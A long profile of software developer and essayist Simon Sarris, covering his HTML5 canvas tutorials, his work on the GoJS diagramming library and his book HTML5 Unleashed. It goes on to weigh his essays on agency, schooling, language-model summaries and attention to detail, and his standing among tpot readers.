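# Simon Sarris: software developer, author of HTML5 Unleashed and essayist

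## Software work: canvas tutorials, GoJS and HTML5 Unleashed

Simon Sarris is a software developer in New Hampshire. He works on GoJS, a commercial library for putting interactive diagrams on web pages, and wrote the programming book *HTML5 Unleashed* (2013). He also publishes essays in the Substack newsletter *The Map is Mostly Water*.

Almost all of Sarris's software work is based on the HTML5 canvas element, which gives a program a rectangle of pixels and a small set of commands for drawing lines, curves, images and text on it. HTML is the language of web pages, and HTML5 was the generation of web standards that browsers adopted around 2010. It added video, audio, drawing and storage, which had until then needed plug-ins such as Adobe Flash.

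Canvas has a small set of drawing commands. In *HTML5 Canvas*, a reference card that the programmers' site DZone published in 2011, Sarris points out that programmers who want a dotted line have to build it from scratch. The bigger nuisance is that canvas keeps no record of the shapes drawn. Drawing a line only changes the colour of some pixels, so there is no line object to move or delete afterwards. To shift the line ten pixels to the right, the program has to wipe all or part of the canvas and redraw what was there with the line in its new place. Mouse clicks are no easier to handle, because the program receives a click as a pair of coordinates that doesn't identify the shape the user meant.

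SVG, the other way to draw in a browser, keeps a reference to every shape. The program gives the line a new position and the browser redraws it, and the programmer can attach a click handler to the line itself. Keeping all those references slows things down. On his card, Sarris rates SVG as generally slower, especially past 10,000 objects, and recommends it for charts, text and mostly static displays, with canvas for games and very large drawings. Programmers who wanted canvas's speed but also wanted users to be able to drag shapes had to write their own code to keep track of them. Sarris first explained to other programmers how to do that, then helped build a product that does it for them.

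### How Sarris came to canvas

Sarris says in his July 2025 essay *Californias* that he learned to program through Geocities, a free host for personal web pages, and took up canvas after a boss asked whether he knew anything about it. He didn't, but he promised to learn, and the subject became a minor obsession. He began answering canvas questions on Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, and says that after a while he had answered about 13% of all the canvas questions ever asked there. He also kept a blog of tutorials, which he says nobody read unless they needed help with canvas performance or interactivity.

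About a year after the boss's question, a California company called unexpectedly to offer Sarris an interview. He thinks it called because web searches at the time made him look like the person who knew the most about canvas, which he says may have been true. The company paid for his flight, his hotel and a rental car for several days, apparently hoping he would come to love the place. After a Saturday dinner with about a dozen employees, they handed him an envelope with an offer well above his salary. He thought about it at home for several days, then turned it down because the idea intimidated him and he didn't want to leave New Hampshire. The publisher Pearson also invited him to write a book, and he accepted.

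InformIT's *Simon Sarris*, a page in Pearson's online shop, credits Sarris with the most Stack Overflow answers under both the Canvas and HTML5 tags. This is bolder than his own claim of 13% of canvas questions, but the two are compatible, because 13% could easily be the largest individual share when many people answer. The figure can't support a first place under HTML5, though, which is a much broader tag. The author's note on the 2011 card is more modest and puts him among the top contributors for canvas. All three statements come from Sarris or from a publisher selling his work, and none includes a count. It seems safe to say that he was one of the site's most active canvas answerers in those years, but I would treat the exact rank as publicity.

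### The tutorials: finding the box under the mouse

The tutorials are a better guide to Sarris's work than the rankings, because readers can see the code. DZone copied the first, *Making and Moving Selectable Shapes on an HTML5 Canvas*, from his blog, and it has had about 40,000 views there. It sets up a canvas 400 pixels wide and 300 high, and a list that stores each box's position, width, height and colour. The program first adds an orange box with sides of 40 pixels and its top left corner at (200, 200), then a blue one with sides of 25 pixels at (25, 90). Coordinates are measured from the top left of the canvas, so the orange box covers 200 to 240 in both directions, and the blue one covers 25 to 50 across and 90 to 115 down.

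Now the user presses the mouse button at (210, 210). The program has to work out which shape, if any, lies under the pointer, which programmers call hit testing. Sarris uses a second canvas of the same size, which he calls the ghost canvas and never adds to the page, so nobody sees it. The program clears the ghost canvas and goes through the list backwards, because the box it drew last is on top. It draws the blue box on the ghost canvas in black and reads the pixel at (210, 210) as four numbers, for red, green, blue and opacity. The opacity is 0, so the blue box doesn't cover that point. Next the program draws the orange box and reads the same pixel again. This time the opacity is above 0, so the orange box is under the pointer and the search stops.

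The program then marks the orange box as selected and stores the click's offset from the box's top-left corner, 10 pixels across and 10 down. If the mouse moves to (260, 230), the program subtracts the offset and puts the corner at (250, 220). Without the subtraction, the box would jump so that its corner sat under the pointer.

Sarris knew it would be easier to check whether the click falls within each box's width and height, but he rejected that method because a programmer might later want to select lines, triangles or text. The ghost canvas handles all of these by reusing the code that already draws each shape, so a new kind of shape needs no new test and the result is exact to the pixel.

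This general method is slow because a click on an empty part of a canvas with 1,000 boxes requires 1,000 drawings and 1,000 pixel readings. Sarris writes in his reference card that working with pixel data is very slow compared with drawing images, and advises doing it only when a program absolutely needs individual pixels.

His rewrite, which DZone carried as *A Gentle Introduction to Making HTML5 Canvas Interactive*, drops the ghost. Each shape now comes with a function called "contains", which takes a point and returns true or false. For a box with its corner at (x, y), width w and height h, a click at (mx, my) is inside if

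x ≤ mx ≤ x + w and y ≤ my ≤ y + h.

Given the same two boxes and the same click, the rewritten version rules out the blue box because 210 is greater than 50, then selects the orange box because 210 lies between 200 and 240 both horizontally and vertically. The search takes a handful of comparisons, without drawing or reading any pixels. However, the programmer has to write a new test for every new kind of shape, which is easy for a circle and fiddly for a curve or a piece of text. This approach still seems better for most diagrams, since they consist largely of shapes with simple outlines. Sarris calls the new version vastly cleaner and refers readers who still want the ghost canvas to the old one.

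Both versions handle redrawing in the same way. A timer runs the drawing routine every 20 milliseconds in the first version and every 30 in the second. To avoid redrawing when nothing has changed, the program keeps a flag named "valid". Adding a box, dragging one or changing the selection sets the flag to false. The routine does nothing unless the flag is false, in which case it wipes the canvas, draws every shape in order, outlines the selected one and sets the flag back to true. Sarris admits that redrawing the entire canvas because one small box moved is still excessive, but leaves further optimisation out.

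A comment in both versions of the code describes the flag backwards, as if true meant "redraw". DZone's copy of the rewrite also has a bug. The drawing routine is meant to skip shapes outside the visible area, but it uses "return", which ends the whole routine instead of moving on to the next shape. If a user drags one box off the edge, every box after it in the list disappears. The routine also never reaches the line that sets the flag back to true, so it clears and redraws the canvas every 30 milliseconds, which the flag is meant to prevent.

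*Selectable Shapes Part 2* (Sarris, 2011) adds eight small squares around the selected box for resizing it. Each needs its own arithmetic. For example, when the user drags the square in the middle of the orange box's top edge up to 180, the program has to move the top of the box from 200 to 180 and also raise the height from 40 to 60, so that the bottom edge stays at 240. Sarris already uses plain bounds checks to tell whether the mouse is over one of these squares, because they will always be rectangles.

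Other people reused the code. The programmer Andrew Clark merged the rewritten first part with the older second part, put the result on GitHub and credited Sarris.

### GoJS and Northwoods Software

Sarris was working with canvas professionally by the time these tutorials reached DZone. The author's note on the 2011 card describes him as a core developer for web development at Northwoods Software, working on a full diagramming library for canvas. *Californias* doesn't name the boss who asked about canvas, but the company was probably Northwoods.

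Northwoods Software is a private company in Nashua, New Hampshire, that long predates HTML5. Its *About Northwoods* dates it to 1995, though a company-written profile on the site Modeling Languages says 1994 and adds that the founders were engineers who had left Digital Equipment Corporation. They began with Sanscript, a programming language that needed such a strong visual layer that its graphics library became a separate product. Northwoods has since built diagram libraries for a series of platforms, starting from scratch each time, and GoJS is its library for browsers.

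GoJS began as a placeholder on Northwoods Software's forum. The company's *GoJS diagramming for HTML5 Canvas and JavaScript* announced a future product, then a private test version, and a customer who had asked about the timetable thanked "Simon" for the reply. A public test period followed. Northwoods Software's *GoJS beta* tracks it from version 0.6.2 to 0.7.0, with new releases at least once a week. The profile on Modeling Languages dates the launch to 2012, but the product's home page gives "since 2011", which presumably counts the test versions.

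The list of boxes in the tutorials mixes what each thing is with its position and colour, while GoJS separates them. Northwoods Software's *Introduction to GoJS Diagramming Components* explains that the programmer supplies a model, made of plain JavaScript objects that hold whatever data the application needs, and a template, which describes how to draw each node. For an organisation chart, the model might be a list of employees and their managers, and the template a rounded rectangle with a name in it. Data binding connects the two, so changing a name in the model changes the text on the screen, and editing the text changes the model, which is the only part that needs saving.

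GoJS layouts calculate positions, so the library can arrange the employees as a tree without anyone entering coordinates such as (200, 200). The library also keeps a history of changes for undo and redo, including edits that the user started and then cancelled. The sample in Northwoods Software's *GoJS, a JavaScript Library for HTML Diagrams* defines a small graph with nodes such as Alpha, Beta and Gamma and the links between them. That definition is enough to let users select and drag, which took pages of code in the tutorials. Users can also copy, delete, pan and zoom, and all of these actions work by mouse or touch.

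The person who submitted GoJS to Hacker News in 2012 recalled in a later thread there that they hadn't known whether people would accept canvas's limits, or pay for a JavaScript library at all. They argued that the price was justified because buyers get thousands of hours of other people's thought, which saves them time. Others replied that open-source libraries are free and often better, and that buyers can't know in advance how many days a paid library will save. One reader's startup struggled with free charting tools for eight weeks, then bought a commercial one for about $3,000 a year, which the reader estimated saved over $10,000 immediately. Commenters quoted GoJS prices ranging from $3,495, with a year of support, to $24,930 for perpetual distribution rights.

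Enough customers paid to keep the library going. Northwoods Software's *Interactive diagramming for every industry* lists Airbus, Siemens, Visa and Bosch among its users, and personal, non-commercial use is free. Northwoods Software's *Build interactive diagrams* claims over a quarter of the Fortune 100 as customers, though the figure is the company's own and covers all its frameworks.

Northwoods released GoJS 4.0 in June 2026, and the account simonsarris posted the product page to Hacker News under the title *GoJS – Interactive diagramming for every industry*. According to Northwoods Software's *GoJS Change Log*, large graphs now respond faster, especially during dragging and "object picking" (hit testing). The largest gain is in the force-directed layout, which arranges a graph by treating nodes as if they repelled one another. Calculating the repulsion between every pair of nodes in a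 2,000-node graph would take about two million calculations per step. The new version uses the Barnes-Hut approximation, which treats a distant cluster of nodes as a single node. Northwoods measured speed-ups of seven to ten times on graphs with a few thousand nodes. The release also replaces many bare text labels with named constants, so that programming tools, including AI tools, can catch a misspelling before the program runs.

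Sarris wrote "I make GoJS" in his Stack Overflow profile, which dates from 2021 at the latest, and his Hacker News profile, under the name simonsarris, still had the same words in 2026. Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products, also lists him as a maker of GoJS, alongside a thesaurus called Careful Words. He makes GoJS as a long-serving member of a small team. The Northwoods Software forum has five administrators, "walter", "jhardy", "simon", "ryanj" and "ian", and the company promises that the engineers who write the library also answer support questions.

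Sarris's length of service is better documented. The card lists him at Northwoods in 2011, and the forum account "simon" posted the notices *GoJS 3.0.24 released* on 17 June 2025 and *GoJS 3.1.3 released* on 12 December 2025. Together with the 2026 profile, these indicate about fifteen years of work on GoJS. It remains unclear which parts of the code he wrote and exactly when he joined.

### HTML5 Unleashed

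In July 2013, the Pearson imprint Sams published the book that Pearson had asked for. *HTML5 Unleashed* (Sarris, 2013) covers the whole of HTML5 in 432 pages for intermediate and advanced readers. O'Reilly's contents list for the book has 13 chapters, each of which can be read on its own. Four deal with canvas, including chapter 6, which reworks the tutorial about making and moving shapes, and chapter 7, which is about performance. The other nine cover topics such as page structure, video and audio, location, storage and messaging.

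That breadth was the publisher's idea. Sarris writes in *Californias* that he only wanted a book on canvas, and that reviewers who loved the book really only mention the canvas part. For example, one reader who had worked with canvas for years and bought a used copy without expecting much singled out the explanation of how a program addresses individual pixels.

The rest of the book has also aged worse than the canvas material. Chapter 10, on storage, teaches WebSQL, a small database inside the browser, and the Application Cache, which let a page list the files it needed to work offline. Firefox never adopted WebSQL, and Safari and Chrome later removed it. Chrome and Firefox also removed the Application Cache. Canvas is still in every major browser, and its basic drawing commands work as they did in 2013.

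Sarris concludes that *HTML5 Unleashed* was not worth the time. It took up his nights and weekends for a long while, the publisher chose an ugly cover, and the book sold poorly despite some nice reviews. He blames the poor sales on his own obscurity, since he had no Twitter following and no friends in the technology business, and so had nobody to market it to. He thanks his Substack readers, who have since given him "much more for much less". The Australian bookseller QBD now lists the paperback as out of print.

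## The essays: agency, schooling and attention to detail

Sarris writes *The Map is Mostly Water*, a Substack newsletter of essays that he sends by email and posts on the web, and he thanks its readers in *Californias*. Its exact start date is unclear, but he was publishing on Substack by 2020. In September 2022 a reader on Twitter described *In Praise of the Gods*, his essay about what rational people overlook in stories, alchemy and religion, as just over two years old. The canvas tutorials and the book, his earlier writing on record, are technical.

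Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists 73 issues of *The Map is Mostly Water* up to about April 2025 and describes it as weekly. Sarris's own archive shows a much slower recent pace, with twelve posts between 19 October 2024 and 5 March 2026, about one every six weeks, and nothing newer as of late May. Some of these posts are practical, such as those on what a hornbeam hedge costs and what a baby needs, while others are reflections on school, AI or pleasure. His practical writing on houses and gardens includes a 2023 gardening guide and a 2024 post on buying a house or land, subtitled "A lesson in ignoring economics". It also includes *Designing a New Old Home* (Sarris, 2026), a series about building a traditional-looking house in New Hampshire, with instalments on what to do without and on heating, cooling and airflow. The March 2026 instalment, on mistakes, is for paying subscribers.

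Sarris also made Careful Words, an online thesaurus for writers. On Product Hunt, he says that it offers unusual synonyms and historical quotations, and that typing a word after the site's address brings up its entry. Boing Boing's *careful words a more civilized thesaurus* (2022) quotes him as saying that he had added "perhaps too many" synonyms and meant to curate them when he had time. The quotations fit a taste he explains in *Long Distance Thinking*. He thinks English has become compacted, like soil, and compares the definitions of "contemplate" in three editions of Webster's dictionary. The 1913 edition illustrates the word with lines from Milton and Byron, while the modern one uses everyday sentences and explains them in brackets.

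### The argument about agency

*The Most Precious Resource is Agency* (Sarris, 2021) states his main idea. It starts with examples from the early chapters of biographies. Leonardo da Vinci was an apprentice in Verrocchio's studio at 14, and Walt Disney was delivering newspapers at 11. Andrew Carnegie left school at 12, became a telegraph office boy at 13 and persuaded his superiors to teach him how to operate the telegraph. By 16 he was his family's main earner. Sarris says these people had "useful childhoods" because they did work that they and their society considered worthwhile.

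Sarris defines agency as the capacity to act, rather than just letting things happen to you. Carnegie's job as an office boy was one opportunity, and asking to learn the telegraph was another. Leonardo had plenty of small commissions, but he gave them up to offer his services to the Duke of Milan. Sarris asks what would have happened if both had been required to stay in school for ten more years.

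Sarris then argues that such openings have mostly disappeared. A telegraph office let a 13-year-old learn the newest technology while doing something useful, and he asks what the equivalent would be today. He thinks technology is only a small part of the problem. At 13, Steve Jobs phoned Bill Hewlett, the co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, and got a summer job there. Sarris says this would have been unremarkable in Carnegie's day, was surprising in 1968 and is unthinkable now, because adults can no longer imagine what to do with children.

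Sarris argues that people now see passing on skills as the task of schools, when it used to be a normal result of working. Children who are old enough to understand how the world works therefore spend years in school waiting to take part in it, doing work that nearly everyone knows is fake. He finds it natural that they grow up thinking all work is fake. He says some learn to be helpless and stop treating the future as real, and some graduates are almost terrified to leave university.

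Sarris sees programming as an exception, because parents still allow it despite the demands of school, and nobody needs a building permit or a professional qualification to start. He became a programmer because he wanted to make things and could do so on Geocities when he couldn't at school. He concludes that learning comes from doing and imagination comes from making things, and that most people have the order backwards.

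### From the agency essay to "School Is Not Enough"

Palladium, a magazine about governance, published the expanded version in June 2023. *School Is Not Enough* (Sarris, 2023) keeps the biographies and the complaint about fake work but drops Geocities. It also drops a mention of the Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to skip or leave college, and a remark that modern ideology plays down agency by attributing success and failure to systems and society. It replaces these with a long second half of advice.

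That advice is mostly for parents, because Sarris thinks waiting for school reform would be a mistake. The internet already lets a motivated 12-year-old learn timber framing or serious bread-making from people who will answer questions for free. A child absorbed in the building game Minecraft may really want to build, and the parent's job is to notice this and supply materials, time and a harder project.

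His main example is a 13-year-old who learns to make and sell a pastry. The child would choose one that is easy to understand and very hard to master, bake a batch every day and keep a record of progress. Once the pastries are good enough, the child could sell them somewhere with regular customers, such as a local soccer practice. Sarris prefers this to the lemonade stand that parents often suggest for teaching a child about business, which he says only teaches the child to wait and occasionally beg. He thinks a teenager with a helpful parent could make thousands of dollars selling pastries, but he cares more about the confidence of a child who, after a summer of doing so, "knows that he can make anything".

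The version that Sarris posted on Substack in October 2024, *School is Not Enough* (Sarris, 2024), is nearly the same as the 2023 one but often milder. He replaced the claim that adults had engineered children "to be useless" with "to be in storage". He now calls the results of mass schooling "predictably average" instead of "predictably mediocre", and concedes that this is not terrible for the average person. That makes his complaint more about unusually able children and less about schooling as such.

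### Objections and replies

The biographies can't show that early work makes people remarkable, because biographers choose subjects who became remarkable. Most nineteenth-century messenger boys never became rich, and their lives aren't in the biographies. To test the claim, Sarris would need to compare how often children who worked early and children who stayed in school went on to do something exceptional. Some of his examples also don't conflict with schooling. Jobs's job at Hewlett-Packard was a summer job, and Sarris himself notes that Vladimir Nabokov published his first poetry collection at 16, while still at school.

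Early work could also be a result of agency rather than a cause of it. In a Hacker News discussion of *School is Not Enough* (Gooblebrai, 2024), one commenter suggested that agency may be innate. If so, the boldness that led Carnegie to ask about the telegraph would also have helped him later in business, and the office job might have contributed little. A reader of the 2021 essay had made a milder claim, that great people have fixed characteristics but also need the right surroundings. The biographies don't show which explanation is correct.

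Early work was also often harmful. Sarris anticipates this objection in all three versions. He says that he isn't worshipping employment and that children shouldn't be bobbin boys, who changed the spools in textile mills. But he adds that nobody would call Jobs's summer job exploitation. He argues that people who are asked to do more become able to do more on their own. The distinction is reasonable, but it weakens the historical half of his case. The essay mentions that Carnegie's telegraph job was his second. His first was as a bobbin boy in a cotton mill. The same labour market supplied both jobs, and the mill job was much closer to what most working children did.

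A reader of the 2024 version makes this point in the comments. The reader argues that before mass schooling, most children did whatever manual labour their parents needed, which prepared them for little except their parents' occupation. The reader says diarists during the Great Depression often lamented having to leave school for work. The reader adds that public schools, which about 90% of American children attend, still produce plenty of exceptional young musicians, scientists and artists, and that school gives children hours each day outside their parents' control.

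This last point is awkward for Sarris, who calls the parent "the ultimate mentor". His remedy works best for children whose parents have time, money and an interest in the project. A child without such parents may find more opportunities at school than at home, and *School Is Not Enough* offers that child little beyond the internet.

Another commenter in Gooblebrai's thread objected that people can learn some things only by doing, but learn others a hundred times faster if they study the theory first. The commenter thought the famous examples probably stood out because they had mentors who could tell them which kind of learning a problem needed. Leonardo did have a mentor, Verrocchio. Sarris admires apprenticeships but says it would be a shame to wait for a mentor. However, a beginner learning from a video has nobody to watch their hands and correct them. A third commenter asked who is making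 their children bake croissants, and whether craft baking is the career of the future. Sarris has a good answer to the career question, which is that the aim is mastery or responsibility and selling the result is a bonus.

David Labaree, a historian of education and emeritus professor at Stanford, republished the Palladium essay on his blog the month it appeared. Labaree (2023) wrote that he couldn't say he bought the argument but found it illuminating. He has since made a similar case without mentioning Sarris. In *Americans Are Overschooled*, Labaree (2026) calculates that he spent 27 of his 78 years as a student, and argues that school teaches children to keep quiet, please the teacher and avoid risks. He wants them to have more chances to fail and recover.

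The two differ on what should fill the time. Labaree misses pickup games and aimless hours with friends as well as part-time jobs, and complains that adults manage children's lives even after school. A parent who oversees a child's daily pastry-making and progress records could easily end up doing the same.

The more modest part of Sarris's argument still holds. A child who makes something difficult probably does learn that other difficult things are possible, and long school days leave less time for making things. Sarris himself is a fair example, since he started with Geocities and later learned canvas because a boss asked about it. But he found Geocities while he was still in school and went on to college, so his history better supports giving children time to make things than taking them out of class.

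### Summaries and language models

*Long Distance Thinking* disputes the saying that you don't understand an idea unless you can explain it to a six-year-old. Sarris argues that some knowledge has to be learned by doing and can't be put into a few words. He writes that a carpenter's knowledge is in the hands, and that an apprentice has to find it with their own. He also describes a policy that was easy to explain but ignored most of how a forest works. In the 1930s the US government decided to put out every forest fire early to prevent large ones. By the 1960s it was apparent that no new giant sequoias had grown in California's forests, because they need fire to reproduce. Dead wood had also built up in dry areas, which made later fires more dangerous.

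*Resist Summary* (Sarris, 2024) applies the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Sarris thinks they help people learn very simple things but get in the way of learning anything complex or creative. A summary strips out context, and a quick answer lets the reader skip building a mental model of the subject. For example, a chatbot might immediately correct a programmer's slow canvas page, but a programmer who works out that the page is reading pixels for every shape can recognise the same fault in the next program. Sarris also worries that people will learn to ask only the questions that chatbots answer well.

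The claim about learners is plausible, but Sarris supports it only with reasoning, and the effect presumably depends on how people use the tool. A student who asks a model to criticise their own attempt still has to make the attempt. The claim is also in some tension with *School Is Not Enough*, where Sarris celebrates free online help for children with no mentor nearby. A chatbot that answers a 12-year-old's questions about timber framing at any hour would seem to be another example of such help.

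His comparison of the models' output to summaries is out of date, because models now write and test whole programs and prove new theorems. These abilities also make his worry about learners more serious, because a student can now hand over the entire task, including the chain of reasoning that Sarris calls "the real learning".

### Pleasure, repair and the later prose

*Resist Summary* defines attention to detail as the opposite of summary. *Viscerality* (Sarris, 2025) argues that outside reading and study, attention to detail is valuable for the pleasure it brings. Sarris treats pleasure as a skill that people can practise, and convenience gets in the way. He calls air conditioning a miracle and doesn't want anyone to give it up, but someone who runs it all summer stops noticing the season and doesn't hear the crickets through an open window. He thinks that over time, people in such surroundings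 use their senses less and have fewer ways to enjoy themselves.

Sarris uses small, domestic examples. A boiled egg can be seen as 6 grams of protein and 5 grams of fat, or as something to eat outdoors from a nice egg cup with a little spoon. Shops sell cherries for much of the year, but he would rather wait until they are in season and then gorge on them. He knows affluent people who drink mediocre coffee because they are too busy to look for better, which he regards as a kind of idleness. He concedes that choosing well takes more effort even when it costs no more money. He says less about readers who lack both spare time and a nearby orchard.

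*Ink in the Stomach* (Sarris, 2026) continues the essay and returns to the idea of learning by doing. The title comes from a Chinese expression for being well read, though Sarris admits he has no idea how common it is. He proposes that knowledge is a sense, which people develop by reading and by repairing things. Someone who has worked on the inside of a house starts to notice materials everywhere and to "see through walls". They also learn how hard such things are to make, and so find it easier to respect them. One reader recognised the experience, having admired cars from the outside for years before retiring and finding the time to learn car repair on a ten-year-old Porsche.

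In the same essay, Sarris defends staying with a place or a person after the first infatuation. He says many people live as if having "one night stands with their environment", while those who keep looking find there is no such thing as just a city. After about a decade of photography, he regrets taking too few pictures, because they help him understand events long afterwards.

The claims in these later essays need less evidence than those in the schooling essays. *School Is Not Enough* links making things to Leonardo and Carnegie, which leaves it open to the objection that many apprentices never became famous. *Viscerality* and *Ink in the Stomach* claim only that paying attention makes ordinary life more enjoyable, which readers can test for themselves. *Viscerality* also returns to an earlier concern, ending with a warning that "the inertia of life" can confine people without their noticing.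 The agency essay described the office worker in much the same terms.

The prose has changed along with the subjects. The schooling essays build a case in long paragraphs, while the later ones are sets of short numbered notes that Sarris breaks up with old paintings. He likes to address the reader directly, often with a question or a blessing ("May this kind of idleness never find you"), and he signs off as if ending a letter, with lines like "Walk more slowly if you can". He sometimes uses internet slang, as when he says that people think luxury is about Mercedes when it is "really fork based". The jokes help because the solemn lines sometimes come so close together that they blur.

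In *Resist Summary*, Sarris advises writers to rely on their own senses and to stop hiding behind "studies show". He follows this advice himself, which suits an essay about eggs and cherries but suits the schooling essays less well. In those, he attributes adolescent depression partly to the lack of meaningful work. That is a claim about millions of people, and he supports it only by saying that it would be surprising if it were otherwise.

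## Readership and place in the tpot scene

Sarris had no audience to market *HTML5 Unleashed* to when it came out, but he now has a sizeable one. Substack describes *The Map is Mostly Water* as having "tens of thousands of subscribers". Kustiq's *The Map is Mostly Water Company Profile*, a business directory entry, still carried the same line in April 2026. The phrase presumably means between 10,000 and just under 100,000, and it doesn't separate paying subscribers from free ones. No equally reliable figure exists for his Twitter following.

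On 25 May 2026, the archive page of Sarris's newsletter showed 1,280 likes for *Viscerality*, 726 for *Breadcrumbs*, 722 for *Resist Summary* and 670 for *School is Not Enough*. The other eight posts since October 2024 had between 38 and 291. The top four account for over 70% of the likes, and the median post has about 210. Readers restacked *Viscerality* 365 times, about twice as often as any other post. A restack is Substack's version of a retweet and shows the post to people who don't subscribe, so some of the 1,280 likes probably came from outside the mailing list.

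Likes can't be used to work out how many readers Sarris has. If he has 10,000 subscribers, 1,280 likes is about 13% of them, but if he has nearly 100,000, it is little more than 1%. Plenty of people read newsletters in their email and never press the like button. The counts aren't quite comparable with each other either. The instalment on house-building mistakes has only 38 likes, but it is for paying subscribers, and the 670 for *School is Not Enough* leaves out everyone who had read it in Palladium the year before. Likes are also a poor guide to how much discussion a post drew. *Breadcrumbs* and *Resist Summary* have almost the same number of likes, but the first drew 6 comments and the second drew 50.

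### Who passed the essays on

Some of Sarris's readers have newsletters and blogs of their own. Paul Millerd writes Pathless Path, a newsletter about leaving conventional careers. In *Do We Go to School Too Long?* (10 June 2023), he called Sarris's *School Is Not Enough* one of the best essays he had read in a while. At the time, the newsletter offered advertisers an audience of more than 12,000. Sarris's essay reached Substack more than a year later.

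Millerd agreed with the essay because he had drifted through school and a career until he was 32, and only then started to test the limits of his own agency. However, his history fits the argument less well than he suggests. Sarris roughly argues that work is meaningful and school is silly, but Millerd writes that he always enjoyed school more than work. The closest he came to meaningful work was spending hours on physics and engineering problems for class, while his internships seemed silly.

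In October 2025, the blogger Stephen Meriwether-Hocker named Sarris's 2021 essay on agency the best thing he had read that week. He quoted long passages about lost opportunities, fake schoolwork and programming, and added that everything Sarris wrote about the software industry matched his own experience.

Catching Strays' *The Age of Agency* makes more use of the essay. It is the first of three Substack pieces about what technologists owe the world, and it criticizes them for reducing agency to being busy. It quotes Sarris's definition of agency to exclude people who rush about reacting to events, and adds that agency also requires a clear idea of what is worth doing.

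Bored Reading, a website that collects blog posts, lists a December 2024 issue of the newsletter Castles in the Sky titled "You're not Simon Sarris." The title wouldn't mean much unless at least some subscribers recognised his name.

### What tpot is

Writers of this kind often follow each other on Twitter, and one loose network of them is known as tpot, short for "this part of Twitter". In *Rational Magic* (The New Atlantis, 2023), the journalist Tara Isabella Burton calls the name a "jokey endonym", or a name the group gave itself. The joke is that the name, like "around here", gives outsiders no idea what goes on there.

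Burton uses tpot as another name for the postrationalists. The rationalist community formed in the 2000s around blogs such as LessWrong, where people tried to reason with fewer biases. Many rationalists were drawn to effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Some grew disillusioned because this seemed to leave out too much of life. Tyler Alterman, a former director at the Centre for Effective Altruism, told Burton that his time there was like having a vitamin deficiency. He came to see friendship and useless kinds of creativity as things he needed to function. Postrationalists kept the rationalists' taste for jargon and open argument, but took up meditation, ritual and even Tarot. Their accounts often mix sincere posts with jokes, and it can be hard to tell them apart.

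Know Your Meme's *Postrat-tpot* describes tpot as a looser group of "mutuals", or accounts that follow each other, who discuss ideas, technology and science and post memes. It says that the community grew up around the coronavirus pandemic, that many prominent accounts also have Substacks, and that some members meet in person at events called Vibecamps.

*Christine's Guide to (one of many) TPOT(s)* (christineist, 2022), written by a participant, advises newcomers to follow people who share an interest and reply to their tweets. After several good exchanges, a newcomer might move to private messages, then a video call, then a local event. Someone who keeps this up gains a few mutuals and eventually feels part of a community. The guide also warns that some users hate each other and that some subcultures clash. A person who reads the same blogs but never talks to anyone would share tpot's interests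 without being part of it.

### Is Sarris part of it?

The best evidence connecting Sarris to tpot is *tpot lore & canon* (christineist, 2024), an October 2024 list of about 90 people, blogs, events and ideas that come up in the scene. Sarris is on the list, so at least one active participant thought that people in tpot ought to know who he was.

Being on the list doesn't necessarily make Sarris a member of tpot, since it also includes Carl Jung's theories, effective altruism and the prediction site Manifold Markets. It is better understood as a guide to what people in tpot talk about. According to a disclaimer at the top, it is only one compilation and doesn't represent the whole scene. The entries are supposed to be in rough order of importance, but Sarris's place about two-thirds of the way down doesn't mean much, because the rationalists' most famous writers, Scott Alexander and Eliezer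 Yudkowsky, are only a few lines above him.

Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, keeps a public list of internet writers he regularly learns from. Sarris was not among its 65 names in January 2026. The list is a poor test of tpot membership, because it also omits Venkatesh Rao, Sarah Perry and Aella, the three people Know Your Meme names as prominent in tpot. Know Your Meme doesn't mention Sarris either, though its selection is very short.

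It seems fair to call Sarris a writer whom people in tpot read, and to leave open whether he belongs to it. There is no good evidence that he has called himself part of tpot, or of how much he talks with its regulars. *In Praise of the Gods*, with its sympathy for religion and alchemy, sounds like a postrationalist essay, but a devout Catholic or a folklorist could have written about the same subject without using Twitter. His readers also overlap with the scene, though this doesn't show that he talks to its writers. For example, Catching Strays quotes him alongside Visakan Veerasamy ("Visa"), whose *Friendly Ambitious Nerds* comes first on christineist's list.

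### The vogue for "high agency"

The word "agency" has become much more fashionable since Sarris wrote about it. Sophie Haigney (2026), in *All the Worst People Seem to Want to Be 'High Agency'*, an opinion piece for the New York Times, reports that Google searches for "high agency" had been rising for five years and had jumped in the last one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, listed becoming high agency first when someone asked him which skills to develop in the age of AI. Tech companies now commonly ask job applicants whether they are "mimetic" or "agentic" (roughly, whether they copy others or act for themselves). ma.tt's *high agency* (2026), a post on the blog of the WordPress co-founder Matt Mullenweg, says the term keeps coming up in discussions about thriving in the AI era.

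Sarris's essay appeared in 2021, five years before Haigney's article, but the timing is probably a coincidence. Haigney says the entrepreneur George Mack helped popularise the idea, and Mullenweg recommends Mack's long essay on it. *The Age of Agency* borrows a definition from Sarris and quotes him by name, but that is little evidence that he started a fashion.

In *Can You Just Do Things?*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk about her forthcoming book, the lawyer turned writer Cate Hall defines agency as the capacity to see and act on all the degrees of freedom that life offers. A person in a dull job, for example, has to notice that leaving is possible and then leave. Sarris's definition covers only the acting, though his examples often involve noticing too. Carnegie had to see that an office boy could learn the telegraph before he could ask anyone to teach him.

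Hall also separates agency from ambition. By 30 she had a Yale law degree and had worked as a Supreme Court attorney, but she says she had little agency because she had never decided that she wanted that life. This distinction is a useful check on Sarris, who takes his examples from the biographies of successful people. He tries to pick out the moments when they left the expected path, so he probably wouldn't count a smooth legal career as agency either. But knowing only that someone became rich or famous isn't enough to tell whether it took agency, and Hall thinks someone with no interest in money or a career can have plenty of it.

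They also focus on different sources of agency. Hall thinks people can learn it, and says the usual triggers are psychedelic drugs, desperation and spending time with people who already have it. She is partly describing her own life, since she escaped an addiction and later worked with colleagues who would question almost anything. Sarris is more interested in whether society gives a 13-year-old anything useful to do. Their views are closest on the influence of other people, since a child in a workshop also learns what is possible by watching adults do it.

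Hall doesn't think agency is good in itself. She worries that the people with the most agency are often the worst, because they never learned the social rules that hold others back. Haigney's main complaint is similar. In Keen On's *Agency, Agency, Agency*, an interview about her article, she says she finds it odd that people promote agency without connecting it to any system of values, and points out that "Dictators are quite high agency." She also sees a taste for gambling in the new version of agency. Someone in San Francisco told her that having a 401(k), the standard American retirement account, was the lowest-agency thing you could do with your money.

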